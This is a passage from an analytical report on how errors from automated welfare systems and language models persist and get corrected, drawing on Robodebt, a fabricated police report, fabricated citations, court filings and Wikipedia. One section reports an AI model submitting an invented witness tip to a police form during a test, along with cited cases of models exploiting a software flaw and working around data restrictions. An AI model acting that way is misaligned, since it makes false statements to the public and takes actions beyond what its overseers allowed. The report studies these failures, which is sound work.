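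The agency stopped the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The review of past cases came after federal officials, including the Michigan congressman Sander Levin, raised concerns, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. By then, claimants were suing, and a local television station had run a series on the false accusations. A state audit in April 2016 found that the agency needed to better explain to people why it was accusing them (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). The poor explanations weakened the only check left in the automatic cases, because claimants can't easily rebut accusations they don't understand.

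### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, used a scoring model to select applications for an official to check by hand. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The official received no explanation of the score.

This arrangement included the human review that Robodebt largely lacked, but the review may have made matters worse. An official who knows only that the computer rated a family as high-risk has a reason to suspect the family but no way to test that suspicion. As the authority then applied the law, parents who could not document part of their costs, or who had missed a small contribution, could have to repay the benefit for a whole year, often tens of thousands of euros.

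Tens of thousands of parents were harmed. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of several hundred families in 2017, but the highest administrative court continued to uphold the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pursuing the matter. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the courts as well as the government and the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

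It is unclear how much of this harm began with the algorithm. Many families came under suspicion because the authority was investigating their childcare agency, regardless of their own scores. Even with a fair scoring model, those families would have faced the same repayment rules and courts. The affair is therefore better evidence about institutions that stop heeding complaints than about the accuracy of scores.

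### How far these cases apply to language models

Robodebt divided one number by another, MiDAS applied fixed rules to wage and benefit records, and the Dutch model produced a risk score. None of the three systems wrote text, so their failures don't show how often a language model errs or how often a caseworker will notice a wrong sentence in a fluent note.

A faulty rule also repeats the same error, which makes it easier to recognise. Robodebt made the same mistake for everyone with uneven earnings, so a lawyer could see the pattern in a handful of cases and a court could reject the method in one ruling. The government could then search its records for every debt based on averaging. A language model, by contrast, may describe a visiting daughter as a resident in one file and get the date of an operation wrong in the next. A single ruling would not cover both errors, and a database search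 would not find them. Robodebt's uniform errors lasted four years in Australia, so more scattered ones could presumably last longer.

Some language-model errors, however, might end much sooner than Robodebt did once anyone notices them, because the agency has less money at stake. Robodebt was a budget measure, and a lawyer suing over MiDAS accused Michigan of "balancing the books" at the expense of the poor and jobless. An agency that admits such an error loses revenue and may owe refunds. A welfare office gains little from a wrong sentence about Mr Hale's daughter and would lose little by deleting it, at least if someone points it out before other decisions depend on it.

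The findings about how the institutions behaved apply to AI, because an institution using any technology can place the burden of proof on the affected person, withhold the reason for a decision and treat each successful complaint as an isolated case.

### A football match that never took place

In October 2025 officials in Birmingham were deciding how to handle a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The city's safety advisory group, which advises on large public events, relied on West Midlands Police to assess the risk. On 16 October the group advised Aston Villa to give the visiting fans no tickets. After heavy public criticism, the group arranged another meeting and asked the police for a written report.

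The report of 24 October stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United, but no such match took place. The home secretary asked Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary for England and Wales, to examine the case. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) reported that one member of the force had told inspectors the statement came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot.

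A senior commander prepared the report and the most senior level of the force approved it. But some of the information had not passed through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on. Anyone could have exposed this error by looking up a list of matches.

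The false match appears not to have influenced the advisory group's original advice. The group gave that advice eight days before it received the written report, and neither of the force's oral briefings contained the error. Cooke writes that the report's inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. That seems plausible for the claims about disorder abroad, but his letter does not date the Copilot search, so the false match may have been added only afterwards. Its most direct effect was to introduce a new error into the group's second look at the ban, which was meant to allow a correction. The group's chair intended to use the report for an entirely fresh consideration.

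People made most of the other mistakes. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and traced only the West Ham match to AI. The report said 5,000 police officers were deployed at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police knew of only one person in a canal, a Maccabi supporter. Cooke attributed the report's general slant to confirmation bias.

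The inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said in the online meeting, because nobody had recorded it and the officer who attended had thrown away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. The office did still have the recording in Mr Hale's case.

The false match also shows how hard it can be to find out where an error came from. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI for the report. He had blamed a Google search, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). He then admitted that Copilot had been used in a letter of 14 January 2026, 82 days after the report. Nothing in the document marked the sentence as AI output, and the most senior officer evidently did not know. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, then said that she had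 lost confidence in him, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026).

Outsiders exposed the problems. On 23 November 2025, *The Sunday Times* reported that the Dutch police did not recognise parts of the force's account. Members of parliament questioned the chief constable, and the inspectors compared the written reports with video of the meetings.

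### A consultants' report with fabricated citations

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review of the computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to write it. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited publications that did not exist and alerted the press.

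Deloitte's corrected review of an automated welfare system appeared in October. It disclosed that the consultants had used a language model, and it removed the fabricated citations and an invented quotation attributed to the court case over Robodebt, another automated welfare system. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee.

At least two organisations, the firm that wrote the review and the department that accepted it, could have caught the errors before publication but didn't. Rudge caught them because he knew the field well enough for an unfamiliar title to look odd, and he was reading for his own purposes, not to approve a draft.

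The department said that the corrections changed none of the recommendations. That is reassuring for the jobseekers, and nobody has shown that the errors led to a wrong decision about any of them. But a source that can be removed without changing the conclusion probably wasn't supporting it. The length of the reference list was therefore a poor reason to trust the report, even where the references were real.

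### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The error in Philadelphia differs from the others because the AI acted on a public system by itself. In July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police website, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips.

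The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July.

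No one reviewed the model's actions before it took them. People only wrote instructions in advance and checked its behaviour afterwards. Whoever wrote the instructions had banned the dangerous actions they could think of, which were logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal details and sending anything destructive, but had not banned filling in and sending a form. An approval step would probably have stopped the tip, since a person reading it would have known at once that a computer program had witnessed nothing.

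Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after its AI model submitted it, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Bot Mutiny notes that the company's own report says it told the police on 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

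Officials had not noticed the tip before the company called. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then searched the site's records and found it marked as spam, so nobody had forwarded it to detectives. It is unclear whether this check would work again, because officials did not explain why the tip had been marked as spam. The empty contact fields may have been the reason, in which case a tip with those fields filled in might have got through. The spam filter kept one message out of the investigation, but it did not alert anyone that an AI system was sending false statements to the police, and the cause remained in place for ten weeks.

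Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour by models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, or worked around restrictions on data. Some of these cases occurred on websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. It has since built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests, and has cut off its internal evaluations from the live internet until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

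### The six cases compared

| Case | Error | Human step | People affected | How long it lasted | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Annual income spread evenly over the year | The accused person had to disprove the debt | More than 400,000 with debts; 381,000 paid | July 2015 to November 2019 | The government, as a court challenge succeeded |
| MiDAS | False or unproven findings of fraud | None in about 22,400 reviewed cases; some staff involvement in about 28,000 others | About 40,000 people in the cases under review; at least 27,800 findings overturned | October 2013 to August 2015 | The state agency, under outside pressure |
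| Dutch childcare benefits | Biased selection for checks, then excessive repayments | Officials checked selected files without seeing reasons for the score | Tens of thousands of parents | Years, until 2019 | Parents' lawyer, reporters, members of parliament and finally the courts |
| West Midlands Police | A football match that never took place | Senior officers approved the report | Visiting fans, though the advice against them came first | October 2025 to January 2026 | Reporters, members of parliament and inspectors |
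| Deloitte review | Fabricated citations and a false quotation | The firm and the department accepted the text | No known individual | July to October 2025 | An academic reader |
| Philadelphia tip | An invented witness statement | Instructions beforehand, checks afterwards | Nobody, as far as the police know | 18 July to 28 September 2026 | The developer |

In five of the six cases, pressure or discovery from outside the organisation was decisive. The exception is Philadelphia, where the developer, rather than the police who received the tip, found the error in its model.

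These cases show that internal checks can fail for years, even when an error affects hundreds of thousands of people. They don't show how often this happens, or that insiders rarely find errors, because inquiries study failures, and an error that a caseworker quickly corrects leaves no report. If an agency made 1,000 errors, its own staff quietly corrected 990, and reporters exposed the other ten, the public record would contain only the errors that outsiders found.

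The size of an error also affects whether it gets an inquiry. The Robodebt commission received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). No government would do this for one pensioner's rent support. The errors that inquiries describe are therefore likely to be large, uniform and expensive, and these are also the errors that give the most people a reason to complain. Small, scattered mistakes of the kind a language model makes could be far more numerous and never appear in an inquiry.

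Anthropic says in its report that it wants to publish accounts of unintended behaviour more often, including cases that did little damage. If public agencies did the same with errors their reviewers caught, researchers could compare the checks that worked with those that failed. But a company that reports on itself chooses what to include. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure but told reporters that it underlined the need for credible outside verification.

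### Warnings that came early

The benefit systems and the language-model cases failed at different points. In Australia and the Netherlands, people recognised the error years before it ended. Claimants complained, lawyers won cases or took them to the press, and an ombudsman published criticism. More careful reviewers would have helped little, because the responsible agencies already had the information and did not act on it. In the preface to her report, the Robodebt commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote that it was remarkable how little interest officials had shown in whether the scheme was legal.

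In the language-model cases, there is no sign that anyone ignored a warning before the error became public. Nobody had looked up the match at the police force or the citations at the department. The correction took weeks after outsiders pointed out the fabricated citations. The police force took longer, partly because its chief gave a wrong account of the source. Reviewers with more time, or software that checks whether a cited work exists, might have prevented these errors but would not have helped against Robodebt.

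This difference probably reflects whether the institution depended on the error. A fabricated citation was an accident that nobody had reason to defend once it was discovered. Income averaging was how a budget measure was supposed to raise money, so admitting the error meant abandoning the measure. If an office comes to depend on AI notes to cut its staff, people could defend the notes as well.

### What reached the people already harmed

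Stopping a faulty system did not by itself correct its past decisions. Michigan ended its automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months, but was still reviewing old cases in May 2017, 21 months later.

By then the state had paid out $722,093 in refunds on the overturned staff cases. It owed a refund in only 13% of them, about 890 cases, and in many of the others it had never collected the penalty. The figure does not cover other losses from a fraud finding, such as legal fees or a lost job. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by claimants.

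Even a formal correction didn't always reach the other records. Bridge Michigan describes a claimant whom the agency had cleared of fraud. The state had already intercepted her $614 tax refund in 2017, and it later took nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks towards a debt of almost $2,600 that it said she still owed. Her lawyer said he heard of similar problems every day. This case illustrates premise 5, because the debt remained after the finding it was based on had changed. The evidence is one person's account and her lawyer's impression, so it can't show how common the problem was.

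Australia's repair went further. Field reports that the government has scrapped or repaid most of the debts, and in 2020 it reached an A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims. This was easier because the debts shared a cause, so the government could identify those that relied on averaging. But money could not repair all the harm, and the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. According to SBS News, Holmes considered a special compensation scheme impractical. In the Netherlands, officials were still assessing parents' claims years after the government had resigned.

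Michigan's main reform was to have trained staff make every finding of fraud, and a February 2017 agreement, reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, committed the agency to its new practices. This restored the safeguard that the automatic cases had lacked. But staff had also been involved in 6,872 findings that the state later overturned, most of them because a federal department had rejected the rule the staff were applying.

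## Tracing errors and corrections through public records

The errors that lead to an inquiry are usually large. To study ordinary ones, researchers can pick an item they know to be false, find the records that repeat it and count how many carry the correction. This directly tests premise 5, that corrections do not reach the copies. It can also give rough values for k and c, the copying and correction rates in the earlier model. The method needs records that outsiders can search, such as research papers, court rulings and Wikipedia articles.

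### A retracted trial and the works that cited it

In 2005 a medical journal published a trial in which omega-3 fatty acids appeared to reduce inflammation in people with a chronic lung disease. The journal retracted it in 2008 because one of the researchers had falsified the data. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Illinois, and her colleagues tracked citations of the trial through the end of 2019, so the case shows how well a correction spread before generative AI.

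The team found 148 works that cited the trial and were able to read how 112 works published after the retraction used it. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Retracted scientific paper persists in new citations, study finds*, 96% of the 112 did not mention the retraction, and about two in five of those described the trial in detail. Members of Schneider's team had written three of the five works that did mention it.

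The University of Illinois News Bureau also says that citations rose after the retraction. The total rose from 32 in the three years before it to 116 in the eleven years after, but the average was about 11 a year in both periods. The retraction therefore did not visibly slow the citations or speed them up.

The false finding also reached works that never cited the trial. Schneider's team took 35 of the more recent papers describing the trial and examined 152 works that cited them. Of those works, 23 seemed to rely on the falsified results. That is about 0.7 further errors per paper, below the threshold of 1 at which errors start to grow. However, the team left out the older papers, which had most of the citations. In total, 60 papers had described the trial without noting a retraction (some appeared before it), and other works had cited them 1,481 times. If the same share of those works,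 15%, relied on the false results, each paper would have produced nearly four further errors on average. It is therefore unclear whether even this closely studied error was growing.

This trial may be unusual, because it was the first of its kind on its question and researchers had little else to cite. But a larger comparison found a similar pattern. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes research on clinical trials that had together collected more than 10,000 citations. Citations to papers with a retraction or other warning rose and fell much like citations to papers without one. This did not surprise the researchers, because the notices came years after publication. Earlier studies, however, had found that retraction reduced citations by a third to two thirds.

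### How many papers cite works that do not exist

A reader who looks up a retracted paper may find the retraction notice, but a fabricated citation refers to a source that doesn't exist, so there is no original to attach a correction to. Two studies have each searched about 2.5 million papers for fabricated citations.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* in which Topaz and colleagues audited the references in biomedical papers. They checked references that carried a standard identifier, a code that should lead to the cited work. They counted a reference as fabricated if the code led to something else and they could not find the title in the main scholarly databases. They found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 papers.

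The second study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), searched for the titles of 111 million references. Some real works are missing from every database, so a failed search alone doesn't show that a reference is fabricated. The researchers therefore counted only the excess over the share of searches that failed before language models were widely used. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in biomedical journals and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law papers. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 fabricated citations in 2025.

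Smaller studies of computer science conferences also found an increase. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined three conferences on language technology, and *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined eight on AI and security. The yearly figures for *HalluCitation Matters* come from *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

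| Study | Papers examined | Share with at least one bad reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues, in Badalova and Mayr | 2.5 million biomedical papers | 0.04% in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 conference papers | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 conference papers | 0.89% on average in 2020–24, 1.61% in 2025 |

Xu's figures include real works with badly garbled titles. People made such citation errors long before chatbots, which is partly why the rate was already 0.89% before the recent rise.

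All these studies found that fabricated citations are increasing, but their estimates of how common they are differ. By Zhao's method, the share of papers with at least one fabricated citation rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. Even 2 points is about nine times the *Lancet* audit's rate for 2025. The audit skipped references without an identifier, so it probably missed many fabrications. Zhao's method may count too many, for instance if researchers now cite more web pages and software that the databases do not list.

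Tools that check for fabricated references can wrongly flag real ones. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) rechecked the reference lists of 50 surveys of language-model research. Its first version reported that 17% of references were fabricated, but the corrected figure was about 0.14%. When the true rate is that low, a tool that wrongly flags 1% of real references will report about eight times as many fabrications as there are. RefChecker had a much higher false-positive rate in a test by Badalova and Mayr. It caught 32 of 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones.

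Searching by title also misses some fabrications. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, describes a fabricated reference with a real title and conference but the wrong name for every author. The study confirmed only 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, but the number at the field's main conference rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

### What moderators and reviewers catch

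Zhao and colleagues also measured how many fabricated citations get past the people who screen papers. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, gave the team nearly 31,000 manuscripts that its moderators had rejected. The rejected manuscripts had a much higher rate of fabricated citations than the accepted ones, but 78.8% of all the fabricated citations submitted got through. The moderators were not checking references, and seem mostly to have rejected weak manuscripts that happened to contain fabrications.

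Journals did no better at removing fabricated citations. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained untraceable references and found that 85.3% of the fabricated citations remained. This may slightly overstate the failure, because some untraceable references could be to real but obscure works that a journal was right to keep.

Peer reviewers have little reason to look for fabricated references. Of the 30 reviewers in a survey by Xu and colleagues, 77% said they did not thoroughly check references, and 80% had never suspected a fabricated one. Nearly all respondents held authors responsible for the accuracy of citations. Almost nine in ten of the affected papers in Xu's data had only one invalid reference, so a reviewer who checked five of a paper's 50 references would have a 10% chance of finding it.

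### Whether later papers copy the fabrications

A fabricated citation does limited harm if it stays in one reference list, but the error compounds when other researchers copy it. The best-documented case of apparent copying concerns a real paper. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that gave the same wrong title for a 2020 article on image recognition. They traced the mistake to a likely source, a button on a reviewing website that produces a citation with the wrong title. The error may therefore have entered each paper separately. For another misdescribed work, Xu's team did trace a path from one prominent paper to later ones.

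Evidence on works that do not exist is weaker. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references that match no publication but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Researchers may have copied these references from earlier papers, or a language model may have given the same invented reference to several researchers, as Haber suggests happens with lawyers. Telling these apart would require checking whether each later paper also cites the earlier one, or whether its authors could have seen it.

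Either way, checking becomes less reliable. A careful researcher who looks up a doubtful reference in Google Scholar may find an entry created because another paper cited the same fabricated reference, and take it as confirmation. The second caseworker in Mr Hale's case made the same mistake. Such repetition could also contribute to Hu's synthetic consensus.

### Whether language models know about retractions

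A retraction helps people who ask an AI system about a medical treatment only if the system takes it into account. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three downloadable models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. He gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted wide attention, and asked whether each had been retracted. The models had no web access, but journals had retracted all the articles at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

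The models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted. Their explanations often treated the lack of any mention of a retraction in the abstract as sufficient evidence. All three models were wrong about 125 of the 161 articles, compared with about 98 expected if their errors had been independent. Asking a second model would therefore have helped less than its own error rate suggests, which supports premise 3 of the argument about self-correction.

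A model's warning would also be weak evidence that a paper had been retracted. In a separate test on sound articles, the models wrongly reported a retraction in about 0.06% of their usable answers. Journals retract only about four papers in 10,000, so among 10,000 typical papers, even the best of the three models would be expected to identify fewer than one of the four retracted ones and raise about six false alarms. Some of the false alarms in the test included detailed but invented retraction notices.

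Thelwall tested whether models can recognise a retraction, but not how often they repeat the retracted finding. An earlier study he worked on suggested that such models might never take retractions into account when answering a relevant question. The newest commercial systems are much stronger and can search the web, so they could look up a paper's status. They may not do so without being asked, and the omega-3 case suggests they would not always find the retraction notice. When Schneider's team searched for that trial on 12 platforms, the notice appeared ahead of the article on only four.

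### Fabricated citations in court

Outside research, courts are the best-documented setting for fabricated citations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of rulings that deal with AI-generated falsehoods in court documents, mostly citations of invented cases. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 2,184 entries in October. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

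A British collection has a similar mix. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) attributes 64% of his entries to people or companies without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers. He includes suspected and disputed cases, so not every entry is a proven use of AI.

These collections would be more useful here if they showed who noticed each fabrication. Charlotin's database records the court, the type of party, the AI tool and the penalty, but Vaquill's list of its fields includes none for whether the opponent, the judge or a clerk found the fabrication. Opponents sometimes do, as in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an example of what Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, calls the best-known type of mistake. The airline told the court that it could not find cases the other side had cited. ChatGPT had made them up, and a judge sanctioned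 the two lawyers who cited them.

An opposing lawyer is well placed to catch such errors. Both sides can search the same court records, some of them with free tools like those Hicks describes, so checking whether a case exists takes minutes. The opponent has to read the cited cases anyway to answer them. Exposing an invented one damages the other side's argument and may get that side penalized. The judge also has to rule on the objection, whereas a journal can leave a reader's complaint unanswered.

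Judges have no such stake in the outcome and can miss what an opponent would look for. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in Georgia, a trial judge signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two invented precedents. The wife pointed out the fabrications on appeal, and in 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. The error was corrected because the wife, having lost, had a reason to check the citations and a court that would hear her appeal.

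Removing a fabricated citation can leave the error in place. In an Oregon case described by Vaquill, lawyers deleted the invented cases from a document but kept the legal claims those cases had supported. The court refused to accept this as a correction and called it a cover-up.

The opponent's check fails when there is no capable opponent. A tenant without a lawyer may not know how to look up a precedent, and some applications are uncontested. The check is also weaker for subtler errors, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the claim, because a lawyer has to read the case and may have to argue about what it means.

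### Why a falling count is hard to interpret

The number of cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He mainly credits better AI models and tools, and considers the problem small overall. That may well be right, but the count depends on more than the number of errors:

recorded cases = filings with fabrications × share detected × share that a court discusses in a ruling.

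The 376 cases could come from 400 filings with fake citations if courts caught and discussed nearly all of them, or from 4,000 if they did so for about one in eleven. The count would fall if AI systems invented fewer cases, but also if judges grew tired of writing about them or the remaining errors became harder to notice. Charlotin states that the database does not track all fake citations.

The *Lancet* audit found that fabrications in biomedical papers were still increasing in early 2026. Many of those papers were probably written months earlier with older tools, so the increase is consistent with the decline in the court figures. Research papers may show a similar decline later.

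Two groups can estimate how many errors remain undetected by searching the same documents separately. Suppose clerks find 60 fabricated citations in a set of briefs, opposing lawyers find 80, and 40 are on both lists. The clerks found half of the lawyers' 80, so they probably found about half of all the fabrications, which would put the total at about 120. Together the groups found 100, leaving about 20 that both missed. This works only if the groups' findings are independent. If both notice the same glaring fabrications and overlook the same plausible ones, the true total is higher than 120.

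### AI answers about the news

People also get false information directly from AI assistants, which now answer many questions that used to go to search engines. The largest test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The EBU, the BBC and other members, working in 18 countries and 14 languages, put common news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to DW (2025).

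The EBU and BBC report that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and included attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and every other assistant had them in less than 25%. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%, so the overall rate of 31% doesn't describe any of the four well.

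The assistants were already improving. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, compares the results with a BBC study from February 2025, in which 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems, against 37% in the later study. The companies have replaced their models several times since then, so the 2025 rates may not apply to current models.

Answers like these are nearly impossible to trace because each one appears on one person's screen, and no public copy exists unless that person shares it. A broadcaster that an assistant misquotes has a strong reason to object but usually doesn't see the answer. If the assistant's developer later fixes the fault, people who read the earlier answer do not hear about the fix.

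### How Wikipedia removes machine-written text

Wikipedia keeps every version of an article, so researchers can date both an error and its correction. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning. These citations lasted a median of 3.68 years before an editor removed them or warned readers in the text.

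Editors tended to repair citations sooner when a program called RetractionBot had flagged them. The bot adds a notice to the reference list, and a person then has to decide what the article should say. Shi and colleagues did not assign flags at random, so the difference could have other causes. Editors were slower to correct citations of papers that other researchers had cited often, perhaps because those papers looked authoritative.

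Since August 2025, administrators of English Wikipedia can immediately delete a machine-written article if it shows clear signs that nobody reviewed it, such as a leftover phrase in which a chatbot addresses its user. Deleting an article normally requires a seven-day discussion, as Heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that articles have to be as quick to delete as they are to generate. The rule mostly catches careless people, since anyone can remove the telltale phrase before posting.

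A later Wikipedia rule, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, goes further. It largely prohibits using language models to write or rewrite articles. Once editors establish that someone has a history of doing this, they can undo that person's changes without reviewing each one. Anyone who wants to restore the text must first make sure that its sources are reliable and support it.

This also removes some accurate text, but it makes whoever wants to keep the text responsible for checking it. Under Robodebt, the people harmed by the errors had to do the checking.

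Such rules need enough editors to apply them. Shi and colleagues cite research showing that a few users can control a small-language edition, which allows false information to persist. In the Greenlandic edition, few editors spoke the language, and a reader needs to know Greenlandic to spot a nonsensical sentence. Its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, asked for its closure in 2025 after finding that people who did not speak Greenlandic had filled it with machine-translated articles. Where a language has little other text online, AI developers may also train on such articles, which could lead to model collapse.

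### What makes correction more likely

These records differ in how much a check costs, whether anyone has a reason to make it, and whether corrections travel with the copies.

| Record | Cost of checking | Who has a reason to check | Whether corrections reach copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Minutes to find a cited work, longer to see whether it supports the claim | Few people; reviewers seldom check references | Rarely: 5 of 112 later works mentioned the omega-3 retraction |
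| Court filings | Minutes to find a case, longer to see whether it supports the claim | The opposing side, if it has the means | An appeal replaces the order, but other documents may keep the claim |
| AI news answers | Minutes if the answer names the right source | The misquoted outlet, which rarely sees the answer | No, earlier readers hear nothing |
| Wikipedia | Minutes for an obvious fabrication, longer for a plausible claim | Volunteers, mainly in large editions | An edit updates the page for everyone, but not text copied elsewhere |

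The comparison between papers and court filings is the most useful, because looking up an invented article takes about as much effort as looking up an invented case. Effort alone therefore cannot explain why reviewers let fabricated citations through. Reviewers lack the motive that an opposing party in court has to look for them. This explanation is an inference from how the two settings work, since nobody knows what share of fabrications courts catch.

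The effort required also depends on how many items need checking. Checking one reference takes minutes, but Xu's team needed 16 people and about a month to verify 2,530 suspicious ones. A lawyer concentrates on the few cases that could decide the dispute, whereas a journal would have to check every reference in every paper.

Zhao and colleagues argue that fabrications are probably easiest to find in science, which has large indexes and layers of review, and that errors are likely to be more common and harder to detect in court filings, clinical notes and government reports. They may be wrong about courts, where an opponent has a motive to look for errors that is missing in science. They are more convincing about case files, because no index lists the facts of Mr Hale's household and the office never shows him the note.

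## Correction by appeals, audits and automated checks

If reviewers miss many errors, an institution can also look for them by hearing appeals, auditing samples or running automated checks. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues in detail for relying less on the individual reviewer. He surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents. He argues that people cannot do the checking these policies require, and that requiring it lends legitimacy to flawed systems. Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgment on a particular output, so his criticism is mainly of individual review.

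For the first claim, Green cites research in which people followed wrong advice and overrode good advice. London police officers, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. The claim is too strong if it means reviewers never help, since Green himself mentions the Allegheny County screeners, who resisted many wrong scores. But he is right that governments seldom find out whether their reviewers can do the job. None of the policies he surveyed required a test of people working with the system before an agency started using it.

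The second claim is partly about blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose the system more responsible than the officers who trusted it. The case shows how blame can fall on a reviewer, but not that the police would have rejected the system if they had been unable to promise human review, which the claim about legitimacy depends on.

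Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a risk score at sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show it to judges if it can't change any.

### Testing oversight before use

Green proposes that an agency should have to do four things before it uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions:

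1. Show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm. Some uses violate basic rights, and others depend too much on individual circumstances.
2. Show that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the stakes.
3. Test whether people make better decisions with it, first in a laboratory with members of the public and then with the staff who will use it.
4. Publish the evidence and get approval from the public or an elected body, as city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must do for surveillance technology.

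The agency would then keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, since their habits may change.

Measuring how many errors caseworkers catch requires a large sample. If 2% of a welfare office's notes are wrong, a test that keeps that error rate needs 1,000 notes to include 20 errors. If the caseworkers caught 12 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would still run from 36% to 81%. Planting more errors would reduce the number of notes needed, but caseworkers may be more alert when errors are common. Public approval doesn't guarantee that an automated system is sound either, since an elected government introduced Robodebt, Australia's unlawful welfare debt scheme.

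The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, supports Green's call for public evaluation. It lists 12 assumptions that the Supervisor considers mistaken:

1. The system will only meet conditions that its designers expected.
2. It will hand unusual cases to a person.
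3. Automation does not influence human judgment.
4. A decision is not automated if a person supervises the system.
5. Reviewers have the authority to decide.
6. People and machines work better together.
7. Reviewers have suitable tools for overriding the system.
8. Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
9. Oversight can make up for the system's faults.
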